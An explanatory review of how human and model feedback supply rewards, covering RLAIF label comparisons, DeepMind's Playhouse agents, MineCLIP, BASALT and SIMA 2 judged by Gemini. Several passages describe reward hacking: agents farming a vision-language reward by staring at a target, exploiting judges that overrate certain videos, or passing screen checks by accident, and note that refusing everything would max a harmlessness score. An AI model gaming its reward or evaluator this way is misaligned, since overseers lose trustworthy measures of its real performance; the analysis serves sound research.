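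The researchers trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on PaLM 2 Large's labels for the same data. They then used each reward model to train a policy, starting from the same small imitation model and using the same algorithm. Three people rated each item, ranking the outputs without ties. Figures in brackets are estimates for outputs of equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
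|---|---|---|
| Policy with model labels preferred to the baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Policy with human labels preferred to the baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| Policy with model labels preferred to policy with human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

The baseline is the model before reinforcement learning. In the uncorrected figures, no difference between the two label sources is statistically significant. The length correction matters more than the choice of labeller, since it removes about half of each policy's lead over the baseline on summaries.

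In the harmless dialogue task, evaluators rated as harmless 88% of the responses from the assistant trained on a model's labels, 76% from the one trained on human labels and 64% from the baseline. This measure ignores usefulness, so an assistant that refused every request would score 100%.

Lee and colleagues estimate that a label costs $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. The model estimate covers two queries, each with 830 tokens (words or parts of words) of prompt and 61 tokens of reasoning. It uses GPT-4's 2023 rates, although the labels in the study came from PaLM 2. The human estimate assumes 304 words of reading at about $0.11 per 50 words, the average rate of Google's annotation service. At these prices, 64,832 comparisons would cost about $3,900 from a model and $43,400 from people. Neither estimate includes setting up the process, and the human one also leaves out the months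 of training and monitoring that went into the 2020 labels.

### What the tie can show

This comparison of label sources is cleaner than most. The pairs, algorithm and starting policy were the same, and people judged the final summaries, which should favour the human labels if it favours either. The two reward models started from different versions of PaLM 2, and the team used a language model's judgement to help choose which stage of each policy to evaluate, but it seems unlikely that either turned a large advantage for human labels into a tie. For short summaries of Reddit posts, a team with a capable language model could probably have done without a new set of human comparisons.

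The experiment still depended on human judgement. PaLM 2 had learned from an enormous amount of human writing and had been further trained to follow instructions. The prompt's definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage repeat, almost word for word, the instructions that Stiennon and colleagues wrote for their labellers. Lee and colleagues also chose the best prompt for each task by checking the model's answers against thousands of human labels. The model therefore replaced people only in the repetitive part of the work.

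A tie in win rates also can't show that two sets of labels are equally good if win rates barely change with label quality. With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeller, agreement with people on summaries was only 62.7%, compared with 78.0% for the large model. Yet evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, close to the large labeller's 71%, and after the length correction both rates were 59%.

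In another experiment, by contrast, two prompts produced labels that agreed with people 76.1% and 78.0% of the time, and evaluators preferred the policy trained with the better labels 59% of the time. Oddly, that policy's reward model was worse at predicting held-out human choices (74.2% against 77.9%). In the main comparison, too, the reward model trained on human labels predicted those choices better (79.3% against 74.2% on summaries), but the resulting policy was no better. Agreement with people is evidently only a rough guide to how good a policy a set of labels will produce.

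Policies with equal win rates can also have different faults. Lee and colleagues noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes made up plausible details, such as the age of a post's author. The policy trained on model labels wrote more run-on sentences and ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?" when the post hadn't asked that. This ending resembles the habit that the smaller reward model of 2020 rewarded. A blind check on 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

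The study also tested a version without a reward model, in which PaLM 2 Extra-Small graded each new summary from 1 to 10 during training. The reward was the average of the ten possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gave each one and rescaled to between −1 and 1. In 60% of comparisons, or 56% at equal length, evaluators preferred this policy to the one trained on the same model's preference labels. One possible reason is that a model judge, unlike a reward model, doesn't go out of date as the policy changes.

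### Comparisons since 2025

Later accounts don't always describe the result as a tie. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) summarises it as a preference for the models trained on AI feedback, which is true only of the harmless dialogue task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) gives a more careful summary, that the evidence suggests AI labels can match human ones on summaries and dialogue, and describes AI labels as abundant but biased.

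A more recent paper, *RLTHF* (2025), also found a near-tie between human and model labels on summaries, but not on dialogue. It trained models on the Reddit summaries and the Anthropic dialogues, using labels from either people or OpenAI's GPT-4o. The training method was direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a policy from preference pairs without a separate reward model. On summaries, the win rates were 59.2% with GPT-4o's labels and 60.2% with human labels. On dialogue, they were 49.2% and 55.7%. Lee and colleagues had found no such gap on helpful dialogue, even with an older labeller, but the training methods differ too much to say why the results differ.

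The same study also tested a method that starts from the model's labels and adds human labels for a small share of the pairs. With 6–7% of the human annotations, it beat training on a full set of human labels for both datasets. The study's explanation is that the method also filters out noisy examples, so some of the gain may come from cleaner data rather than from combining human and model labels.

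*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares the labels directly, without training a policy on each kind. It separates uncontroversial preferences from those people might reasonably dispute, and measures the labels' agreement with a trusted set of human labels.

| Who labelled | Uncontroversial pairs | Potentially controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
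| Language model with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with relevant past examples supplied | 93% | 84% |

People did better than the model on both kinds of pair, leading by 13 points on controversial pairs and 6 on the others. The trusted labels came from people, which gives human annotators some advantage, and a pair can be controversial without being difficult. Still, this suggests that the tie on Reddit summaries may not extend to requests where people weigh several qualities differently.

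For harder instructions, the limited evidence suggests that a model's labels may not be as good as people's. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger labeller might close the gap on dialogue, since agreement rose with model size in Lee and colleagues' tests. They still recommended treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

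## A simulated household: hired raters against scripted task checks

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team used human judgements to train an agent in the Playhouse, their simulated house, and compares it with an agent trained on scripted rewards. The agent walks through the house, moves things and answers questions. The team had to work around the difficulty of choosing between two five-minute recordings of this behaviour, which is harder than choosing between two summaries of the same post because the recordings may have almost nothing in common.

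### Imitation before reward

Before using human judgements, the team used behavioural cloning to train an agent to copy the people in their recorded play sessions. The agent learned to predict the next action of the person carrying out the instructions. The training set for the 2021 version held 275,676 five-minute episodes. According to *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, that agent succeeded in over 70% of its interactions with live users, about three quarters of the rate for human players.

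DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) had explained the reason for this order. Feedback teaches an agent something only if some attempts get a different verdict from the rest. If an agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a rater has to watch about a thousand to see one success, and the rest all get the same verdict. Asking which of two failures is less bad gives the agent a little more to learn from, but progress is still likely to stall early. An agent that has already learned by imitation gives raters a mixture of successes and failures from the start.

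### Five million marks

People then gave instructions to the imitation agent in new five-minute sessions. They made up some instructions and based others on prompts such as "Ask the other player to hand you something". In some sessions a second person watched, took control of the agent when it was failing, finished the task and handed control back. The recordings of these sessions include both the agent's mistakes and the second person's corrections.

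Raters watched the recordings from the agent's viewpoint, skipping back and forth, and clicked to mark important moments. They marked a moment as positive if the agent had completed an instruction or come closer to completing it, and as negative if it had made a clear mistake or done something irrelevant. For an instruction to put an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom, the guidelines listed picking up the duck, moving into the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf as positive events. Negative events included picking up something else, wandering into another room and knocking things over. Raters also marked what the agent said, and a relevant question about which ball to fetch counted as progress.

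The raters made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. The recordings total roughly 30,000 hours. An episode had 1.2 raters on average, so most marks had no second rater's judgment to compare against. The team reports no agreement rate for the marks. For simple verdicts of success or failure on human play, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports that a single annotator matched the majority about 92% of the time, or 88% in balanced accuracy. Both figures are probably slightly too high, since the annotator's own vote seems to count towards the majority.

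### Why raters compared moments within one episode

Preference labels work well when the items being compared are similar. Two Playhouse episodes usually differ in the layout of the house, the conversation and the tasks. The agent may have fetched a teddy bear slowly in one and miscounted some candles quickly in the other. Few people could say which was better, and training a network on their answers would teach it little about either task.

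The team considered asking a person to have the same session with the agent twice, from the same starting conditions. But two long sessions soon diverge, because what the person says next depends on what the agent has just done. Starting conditions can also be hard to restore outside a simulator, where someone has to put back the objects a real robot has moved, such as cups.

They therefore compared each episode with itself at two different moments. If a rater placed a positive mark between an earlier moment $t_1$ and a later moment $t_2$, the team took this to mean that the rater preferred the situation at $t_2$. A negative mark meant the opposite. The reward model is a network that gives a score U, called the utility, to everything the agent has seen and heard up to a given moment, written $x_{\le t}$. For each pair of moments in an episode, the loss to minimise is

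$$L=\begin{cases}-\ln\sigma\big(U(x_{\le t_2})-U(x_{\le t_1})\big) & \text{if all marks in between are positive}\\[4pt] -\ln\sigma\big(U(x_{\le t_1})-U(x_{\le t_2})\big) & \text{if all marks in between are negative}\\[4pt] C\,\big(U(x_{\le t_2})-U(x_{\le t_1})\big)^2 & \text{if there are no marks in between}\end{cases}$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the curve from the Bradley-Terry formula and C is a constant. Training skips any pair of moments with both kinds of mark in between. Because the comparison runs across time, the team named the method inter-temporal Bradley-Terry.

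The first two cases work like the loss for ordinary preference labels, except that they compare two moments instead of two attempts. The third case keeps the utility nearly constant while nothing worth marking happens.

This method loses some information because the marks don't rank episodes against each other. If a quick delivery and a clumsy one receive the same marks, the loss does not directly favor a higher score for the quick one.

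### From utility to reward

The reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1})-U(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is short for everything up to step t. One of the recorded instructions asked the agent to put a roll of tissue in the bath. Suppose the reward model gave these utilities along the way:

| Moment | Utility | Reward since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| The person gives the instruction | 0.0 | |
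| The agent picks up the roll | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| It drops the roll on the floor | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| It picks the roll up again | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| It puts the roll in the bath | 2.1 | +1.2 |

The rewards add up to 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.1, which is the final utility minus the initial one. This holds for any sequence, because every utility in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

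$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = U(x_T)-U(x_0)$$

An agent therefore can't accumulate reward by repeatedly dropping the roll and picking it up again, as long as its utility returns to the same level each time. Rewarding only pick-ups would teach the agent to repeat this cycle.

The sum is not quite exact in training, because the team used a discount factor of 0.96 per step. A reward 17 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one, so the agent gains by making progress early. This fits the finding that the agent trained on marks finished its tasks sooner than the imitation agent.

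The team also tried a simpler design, a network that predicted the marks themselves and gave the agent a reward of +1 or −1 for each. Agents trained on it did better than the imitation agent but significantly worse than agents trained on changes in utility.

### Training the reward model and the agent

The reward model had the same structure as the agent and started from the imitation agent's weights, so it already connected words with objects. In about a third of cases during its training, the team created extra examples of failure by replacing the instruction with one from another episode or the agent's answer with a different one. These swaps nearly always made the behaviour wrong.

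In one recording outside the training set, a person asked for a row of yellow fruit. The predicted reward rose when the agent picked up a yellow fruit and again when the agent placed it on the floor, and fell when the agent grabbed a red one. The team also replaced the agent's correct answer to a question with wrong answers, and the reward turned negative, though less so for plausible mistakes than for nonsense. These examples are encouraging, but they do not give an error rate.

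Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than live users could provide, so the team rebuilt the house from a recorded episode and replayed the person's words and movements step by step, leaving the agent free to act. The recorded person can't react, however, so an agent that asks which ball to fetch gets no answer.

The agent began as a copy of the imitation agent and continued to train on human play alongside the new reward. Its predicted reward rose throughout training, by a similar amount on episodes it had practised on and episodes it had not. The agent had therefore learned to score well under the reward model in general, but this did not show whether it also satisfied people.

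### Marks against scripts

For the comparison, the team used six tasks with scripted checks: going somewhere, lifting an object, placing one object next to another, naming a colour, counting, and saying whether something exists. A program generated the instructions from templates and tested the results. The team trained one agent on these six rewards, again combined with imitation. The agent trained on human marks never received the scripted rewards.

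The agent trained on scripted rewards did well on the six tasks but poorly on the 162 scenarios, which the team had taken from sessions where people tried to give an agent difficult instructions. Each agent attempted every scenario ten times, and people judged the recordings. The agent trained on raters' marks did significantly better than the imitation agent, and better than another imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters.

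The agent trained on human marks also did better than the imitation agent on all six scripted tasks. When asked to put one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often, while further imitation training brought no improvement. So training on human marks raised scores on the scripted tasks, but training on the programs' rewards did not produce an agent that people rated well. Together, these results are stronger evidence than either alone, because each kind of test favours the agent trained on the same kind of reward.

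People also played live with the agent trained on marks in five-minute sessions, giving about 3.5 instructions per session. They judged 89% of the interactions successful, which is 93% of the rate for human players in the same role (the paper also gives 92% in places). The agent's success rate was significantly higher than the imitation agent's. The team reports no live result for the agent with scripted rewards, so the two reward-trained agents can't be compared directly on live play.

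The live result also needs some care because people tend to give slightly easier instructions to less competent agents, as the team had observed in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*. This would make a weak agent look better than it is and reduce the differences in live scores. The scenarios avoid the problem because every agent gets the same instructions.

Human annotators also make errors when they judge recordings. For the earlier set of scenarios, the team reviewed 100 attempts by human players that annotators had marked as failures. They attributed 41 of these to the judging rather than the playing. The annotator had made a plain mistake in 11 and been too strict in 15, and the other 15 were ambiguous, for instance because people disagreed about a shade of pink. Some annotators marked a row of potted plants as a failure if the plants were lying on their sides. The sample included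 only attempts marked as failures, so it can't show how often annotators passed an attempt that should have failed.

### Six tasks or bad scripts?

The agent may have done poorly on the scenarios because it practised too few tasks, or because it learned the wrong thing from the scripts even on the tasks it practised.

The list of scenarios suggests that the first cause is large. Only about 30 of the 162 instructions ask for one of the six scripted activities, even on a generous reading. Nearly 40 ask the agent to build a tower or to arrange objects in a row or a shape, and others ask it to hand something over, push one object with another, or say where the ball is. A perfect script for lifting would give the agent no practice at these tasks. The wording also differs, since the scripts use templates such as "Pick up the X", while one person asked for "the red color object which flies in the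 air". The team presumes that the agent scored poorly because it could not generalise to the range of human requests.

Independent evidence also indicates that the scripts were faulty. On the colour task, a check that expects "blue" may reject "cyan" or "sky blue", so an agent that sees colours well could still score low. When the researchers corrected their counting check, scores moved by up to 30%. Human players did not get perfect scores on the six tasks either, partly because their judgement of when a task was finished did not always match the program's criteria. Used as rewards, such checks could discourage correct answers that don't use the expected word. The team warned about this in 2021, before anyone had tried the checks as rewards in the Playhouse study.

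In an earlier comparison of imitation agents, the ranking by scripted tasks had a correlation of 0.64 with the ranking by live users, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was 0.81 for the ranking by scenarios that people judged. The scripted tasks may have had the lower correlation because they covered few skills, because they measured those skills badly, or both.

The scripts covered only six tasks, which probably explains most of the gap, since most of the scenarios involve activities for which the agent had no scripted reward. A cleaner test would train a third agent on human marks for those six tasks only. If that agent also did poorly on the scenarios, the number of tasks would be enough to explain the result. If it did well, the problem would be the scripts themselves. The team did not run this experiment, so the study doesn't show that human marks are a better reward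 than a correct script for the same task.

In practice, though, the two causes are hard to separate, because every new kind of task needs its own script. Raters, by contrast, can use the same guidelines for a tower of soap and books as for a duck on a shelf. The human reward covered more tasks because extending it required more labour but no new definition of success.

### Two rounds of tower building

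The reward model is reliable only for behaviour close to the agent's current behaviour, so raters have to keep marking episodes as the agent changes. The team tested this approach with two rounds of labelling on one kind of task, building towers. They first collected 55,000 episodes in which people asked the imitation agent to build a tower, with objects and in a place of their choosing. Raters marked the episodes, and the team trained a reward model and then a new agent. After this agent took part in another 66,000 episodes, the team added the new marks to the old ones, retrained the reward model and trained a second agent.

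On tower scenarios kept out of training, each agent outscored the one before, and the second also outscored human players. That is impressive for a task that is tedious to script, because a program would have to recognise a tower made of any objects in the house. But human players are an imperfect benchmark. When the team reviewed failed human attempts at the earlier scenarios, it found that 19 of the 100 players had been clumsy or careless, 13 had run out of time and 25 had not attempted the task.

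The experiment also does not show why the second round helped. The idea of local validity suggests that it helped because the reward model had marks on the first agent's new behaviour. But the model also had more than twice as many episodes in total, and another 66,000 episodes with the original imitation agent might have helped as well. The team did not train an agent that way for comparison, and they list the effect of the amount of data as a question for further research.

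In the main experiment, one round of marks was enough to improve the live results, and the team reports no case in which the predicted reward rose while human ratings fell. Continued imitation may have helped by discouraging the agent from straying far from the kind of behaviour the raters had seen. Movement tasks improved much more than spoken answers.

Even with fresh marks, another weakness would remain, because raters tend to judge what has just happened and every mark counts equally. If a task requires a step backwards, such as taking down a stack to reach the bottom book, raters may mark that step as a mistake and the agent may learn to avoid it. The guidelines for the duck carry the same risk because they list wandering into a room other than the bedroom as negative. An agent that doesn't know where the duck is may have to look elsewhere first. The team suggests collecting judgements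 over longer interactions, which would give the agent fewer signals to learn from.

### A vision-language model that learned the raters' verdicts

Judging recordings took less than a sixth of the human time that live sessions did, but people still had to watch every new agent. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could do the judging instead. They used the 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, a DeepMind model that had learned from a large collection of images and text to answer questions about pictures and video. Without extra training, it judged success in the Playhouse no better than chance.

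The researchers fine-tuned Flamingo, continuing its training on 546,887 recordings of movement tasks that humans had labelled with whether and when the agent succeeded. Where raters disagreed, the researchers used the majority's label. They cut each recording into clips of about seven seconds, kept eight frames per clip and attached a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" The correct answer was "yes" if the clip ended after the moment of success. They trained the parts of Flamingo that process images and left its language model unchanged.

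The model answers the question for each clip, and an episode counts as a success if any answer is "yes". This rule suits tasks in which the agent must do something once, but it makes false successes more likely in longer episodes. If the model wrongly answered "yes" on 5% of failed clips, and the errors were independent, it would pass 14% of failed three-clip episodes.

DeepMind had designed the comparison model specifically to judge Playhouse episodes. It had no comparable general training on images and text. The figures are balanced accuracy, so random guessing would score 50%.

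| Test | Purpose-built model | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings from the same source | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| New agents, familiar tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New agents, new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

People reach about 88%, falling short of 100% because raters disagree. Both models were therefore close to human level on familiar tasks, and they remained so when different agents carried out the tasks. As judges of recordings, they did better than the idea of local validity would suggest. But nobody had trained the new agents to satisfy these judges, so the test with those agents doesn't show how well either judge would work as a reward.

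The third test is closer to what an open-ended environment requires, because its instructions used objects, actions or descriptions missing from the training data. For example, the models had seen agents arrange objects in an arc or a triangle and now had to recognise a square, and the verb "hit" was new. The purpose-built model did no better than chance. Flamingo did better, which the researchers attribute to its earlier training on language and images. But even after training on more than half a million recordings of tasks that raters had labelled, it scored only about a quarter of the way from chance to human level. With equal numbers of successes and failures, it would be wrong on four episodes in ten.

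General training helped more when the camera view changed but the task stayed the same. Du and colleagues also fine-tuned Flamingo to judge a real robot arm inserting and removing gears. When the view switched to a camera behind the basket, the purpose-built judge's accuracy at recognising when a medium gear had been inserted fell from 98.4% to 53.1%, while Flamingo's fell only from 94.4% to 89.8%. Flamingo did less well on new videos filmed by people doing everyday tasks, reaching 62% accuracy compared with 99% on its training examples.

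The study did not train any Playhouse agents using Flamingo's outputs as reward. Du and colleagues thought their model took too much compute to score agents conveniently during training, and they wanted a fuller study of its false positives and false negatives before it was used as a reward. Google DeepMind later used a general model's scores to train SIMA 2 in video games.

They also ran one small test with the robot arm. Each judge selected the successful attempts from a set of human demonstrations, and a policy then learned to imitate them. For inserting the large gear, the purpose-built judge was right 99.1% of the time and Flamingo 95.0%, and the resulting policies succeeded in 33% and 30% of 100 trials. The difference between the policies could easily be due to chance. But the policies were imitating human demonstrations rather than searching for behaviour that the judge would accept,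 so they had little opportunity to exploit a false positive.

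## Video games: a language model as the source of reward

Researchers have used vision-language models both to train and to judge agents in video games. They first used a model that matches video to text, and later used Google's Gemini. Games suit this research because a program can check some achievements exactly, while many other things players do have no clear test of success.

### Four Minecraft tasks without a reward

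Minecraft is a game with no fixed goal in which players dig, build and explore in a world made of blocks. The BASALT competition (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost Lifelike Tasks) set four tasks in it: find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, build a village pen containing at least two animals of one kind, and build a new village house. According to *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the organisers deliberately provided no reward functions, unlike those of a sister competition about mining a diamond.

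A script would struggle to judge whether an agent has followed the instructions. The waterfall has to be "beautiful" and the picture "scenic". The house should match the village's style without exactly copying another house, stand in an appropriate place and leave the village unharmed. Minecraft has no camera, so whatever the agent sees when it ends the episode counts as its photograph.

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes how people judged the 2022 competition entries. For each task, the organisers recorded every agent in the same ten worlds. A judge watched videos of two agents attempting the same task, chose the better one or called a draw, and wrote down a reason. The judges were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who needed more than 10,000 accepted jobs, an acceptance rate above 99% and a basic knowledge of Minecraft.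 The organisers discarded 417 answers, about 12%, because of problems such as duplicated or irrelevant reasons, which left 3,049 comparisons by 65 workers. The same team's *BEDD* (2023), a dataset built from the competition, puts the work at 273 hours, or more than five minutes per comparison.

Judges called a draw in 28% of comparisons for the cave and 44% for the animal pen. A year earlier, a small pool of contractors had called a draw 80% of the time. The agents had improved since then, but the organisers had also changed the judges, so it isn't clear which change made draws less common.

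### From comparisons to a ranking

The organisers turned the comparisons into ratings with TrueSkill, which Herbrich, Minka and Graepel published in 2006. It extends the idea behind the Bradley-Terry model by allowing for draws and keeping track of uncertainty. Each agent's skill has a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, which is large when the agent has few comparisons. The probability that agent A beats agent B is

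$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B-\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+2\beta^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, β is how much an agent's performance varies from one attempt to the next, and ε is the margin within which judges call a draw. After each comparison, the winner's μ goes up and the loser's goes down, and the change is larger if the result was unexpected. A draw pulls the two estimates together. *BEDD* recommends TrueSkill over Elo ratings partly because it can handle comparisons among many algorithms.

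To combine the four tasks, the organisers measured how far each estimate lay above or below the average for that task, in standard deviations.

| Competitor | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert players | | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | Hand-written scripts combined with trained image detectors | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | Copying human actions from the most similar recorded situation | 0.13 |
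| Organisers' baseline | Imitation of human play | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation plus a reward model trained on preference labels | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation, then a reward model trained on preference labels | −0.38 |
| Random agent | Random actions | −1.35 |

These scores are relative to the other competitors, so a different set of competitors would have changed GoUp's 0.73. That score places GoUp above the other programs and far below the experts, but it doesn't show whether any of its houses was acceptable.

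In BASALT, people judged the final agents but supplied little of the reward. The two teams in the table that built reward models from preference labels finished slightly below the baseline, while the winner relied heavily on scripts for carrying out the tasks. This was not a fair test of human rewards, because the organisers retrained the finalists' agents on one graphics processor for at most four days, with at most ten hours of human feedback, and KABasalt had trouble getting reinforcement learning to work with the large model it started from. BASALT is good evidence that people can rank agents on tasks nobody can script, but it is not good evidence that training on those judgements produces better agents.

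Judges also answered more specific questions. Based on their answers, *BEDD* reports that GoUp's agent made waterfalls about as often as the human players did, but chose worse locations and took worse pictures. A script that looked for flowing water would have rated the agent and the humans nearly equal. *BEDD* suggests monitoring simple counts during training, such as right-clicks as a sign of how many blocks an agent has placed, but warns against using these counts as rewards because an agent could easily exploit them.

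### MineCLIP: matching video to words

In *MineDojo* (2022), Fan, Wang and colleagues tried to obtain a reward from videos that Minecraft players had posted on YouTube. They trained a model, MineCLIP, on 640,000 short clips, each paired with the words spoken during it. The model learned to give a high score to a clip paired with its own transcript and a low score to a mismatched pair. The human standard comes only from how players describe what they are doing, since nobody labels attempts as successes or failures.

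During reinforcement learning, MineCLIP compares the agent's last 16 frames with the instruction and with several wrong instructions. For "shear a sheep", these might include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". The reward is

$$r=\max\left(P_G-\frac{1}{N},\,0\right)$$

where $P_G$ is the probability MineCLIP gives to the correct instruction and N is the number of instructions compared. With four instructions, a probability of 0.7 earns 0.45, and anything up to 0.25, the level of a random guess, earns nothing.

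This worked for animals and monsters, which move, but not for stationary things. An agent told to find a nether portal, a gateway to another part of the game, could collect reward at every step by staring at the portal from a distance. For such tasks, the researchers instead rewarded the change in probability from one step to the next. The Playhouse team used the change in utility in much the same way.

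Fan and colleagues first tested MineCLIP on eight tasks that the game can check, such as milking a cow or fighting a zombie. Agents trained with it succeeded 37% of the time on average, compared with 45% for agents trained on a detailed hand-written reward. They call the two comparable because the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.40). However, the test could easily have missed a real difference, because it covered only eight tasks with three training runs each, and success rates varied by up to 40 points between runs. Agents trained with MineCLIP were better at hunting cows (84% against 48%) and worse at shearing sheep (12% against 52%).

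The game also rewarded the MineCLIP agents when they completed one of these tasks. MineCLIP's guidance before completion mattered, because agents with only the final reward almost never succeeded on six of the eight tasks.

Fan and colleagues then used MineCLIP alone on four tasks for which they had no programmed check. To see whether it could also judge success, they had people collect 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each task. They measured its agreement with the human labels by the F1 score:

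$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here TP is the number of successes the model recognises, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives. A model that makes no errors scores 100%. The researchers later added five harder tasks, using 50 YouTube clips for each and a set of negative examples.

| Task | F1 score against human labels |
|---|---|
| Find an ocean | 100.0% |
| Dig a hole | 99.4% |
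| Find a nether portal | 98.7% |
| Lay a carpet | 97.4% |
| Ride a minecart | 95.9% |
| Build a fence | 91.4% |
| Build a swimming pool | 85.0% |
| Build a farm | 78.7% |
| Build a house | 63.7% |

Agreement is nearly perfect when a few frames are enough to judge success, and it falls when the result has many parts. The score for houses is worse than it looks, because a judge that always answered "success" would score 67% on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures. MineCLIP was therefore weakest on the task closest to BASALT's house-building task, where people could at least rank the houses.

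MineCLIP supplied the reward during training and also judged the trained agents' success on the four simpler tasks, where their success rates were between 33% and 98%. Its judgments on those tasks agreed almost perfectly with people's, which makes the figures believable, but an agent that had learned to exploit one of its mistakes would have scored just as well. The same problem arises on a larger scale in SIMA 2.

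### Programs and people as judges of SIMA 2

The agent in *SIMA 2* is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, that takes in screen images and produces keyboard and mouse actions. It first learned from recordings of people playing. In the main reinforcement learning that followed, each task combined a saved game state, an instruction and code that tests whether the agent has succeeded (a verification function). Some tasks added smaller rewards to make the agent follow instructions better.

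Most of these tasks came from people. The researchers placed contractors in random game states and asked them to explore and suggest things to do. The researchers also ran the verification functions over recorded human play to find other moments when somebody had reached a goal, and they removed tasks that a person could not finish in time. A program decided whether the agent had reached a goal, so this stage could only train the agent on tasks whose results a program could detect.

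The evaluation covered more. Depending on the task, the team used one of three methods to decide whether the agent had succeeded.

| Basis of the verdict | How it works | Where the team used it |
|---|---|---|
| Game state | Code reads facts such as an object's position | Research environments, including the Playhouse, and MineDojo's version of Minecraft |
| Screen and controls | Code looks for on-screen text, pixel colours or particular actions | Eight commercial games |
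| Human ratings | Five people independently watch a video and judge it | Six commercial games, on tasks for which nobody could easily write a check |

SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate on both the human-judged and the automatically judged tasks. The similar gains are reassuring, but they don't measure how often a program and five raters would agree about the same video, because the two groups contained different tasks.

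The earlier screen checks counted a success as soon as the right text appeared. If the instruction was "open the map", an agent pressing keys more or less at random could pass by opening the map briefly before the next key closed it. The team now requires the text to stay on screen for several seconds on tasks where this makes sense. An agent that recognises it has finished will pause there, while one that opened the map by accident will usually move on.

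For some tasks, the team also limited how many actions the agent may take after finishing. It added more sequences in which each instruction arrives only after the agent completes the previous one. The SIMA 1 agent scored lower on the new tests than on the original ones. The stricter rules could fail an agent that does the right thing and leaves too quickly, but they make false positives less likely. The team describes these rules as changes to the evaluation.

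### Gemini sets the tasks and scores the attempts

The team used ASKA, a survival game in which the player builds a Viking village, to test whether the agent could learn a new game from its own attempts. Neither the recorded play nor the main reinforcement learning had included ASKA.

One Gemini model looks at the current situation and proposes a task that the agent can probably do. The agent attempts it, and a separate Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100. The scoring prompt contains a rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success. The scored attempts become training data for the next version of the agent, which makes further attempts. The model that proposes tasks can also use the scores to choose tasks that the agent still does badly.

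The team calibrated the scoring prompt on human preference pairs, adjusting it so that Gemini's scores ranked the attempts in the same order as people did. For example, if people preferred attempt A to attempt B, Gemini's scores would match their preference if it gave A 70 and B 40.

This method takes little effort and gives a model judge a human standard, but the pairs can't show whether 50 is the right threshold. Adding 20 points to every score would turn all scores from 30 to 49 into successes without changing the order of any pair. To test the threshold, the team would have to compare the scores with human verdicts of success or failure, which it also collected for game tasks. The paper describes the calibration set only as small and does not report how often the final prompt's scores matched human judgments. Agreement on the pairs used to write the prompt would overstate its accuracy,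 so a fair check would need new pairs.

To test whether the agent improved, the team ran the process on a fixed set of ASKA tasks, without the model that proposes new ones. The tasks included picking up sticks, putting out a campfire, approaching a rain collector and opening the menu of a workshop hut. At the start, the agent scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training, it scored at least 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for several hours.

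If a task's score is an average over several attempts, an agent can succeed on every task and still score poorly on many attempts. For example, a task would pass with 52.5 if half the attempts scored 80 and half scored 25. The comparison with people may also favor the agent, because the rubric takes account of unnecessary actions and the agent had trained on that rubric. An experienced player who looked around before picking up the sticks could lose points for it.

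### Measuring progress with the training judge

The larger problem is that the same Gemini judge supplied both the reward and the scores showing the improvement. Those scores would rise if the agent became better at ASKA, but also if it learned to produce videos that Gemini overrates.

A fairly accurate judge can still supply misleading training data. Suppose it recognises every success but also passes one failure in ten, and the agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts. The judge then passes 28 attempts, of which 8 are failures. If those failures have nothing in common, they mostly add noise. But if the judge tends to pass attempts in which the agent stops near the wrong building, the agent may learn to stop there, and the score it gets from the judge will go up. The agent and the judge are both Gemini models, so they may also make some of the same visual mistakes. If both mistake a water trough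 for a rain collector, the judge won't correct the agent's error.

The best evidence of real improvement comes from ASKA's technology tree, the order in which the game allows a player to gather materials, make tools and build. In another run, Gemini also chose the tasks, focusing on skills needed to advance in the game. A person then gave the resulting agent instructions one at a time, and it got much further than the original SIMA 2 agent, building a shelter within an hour. The game requires the right materials and steps to build a shelter, so a high reward from Gemini isn't enough.

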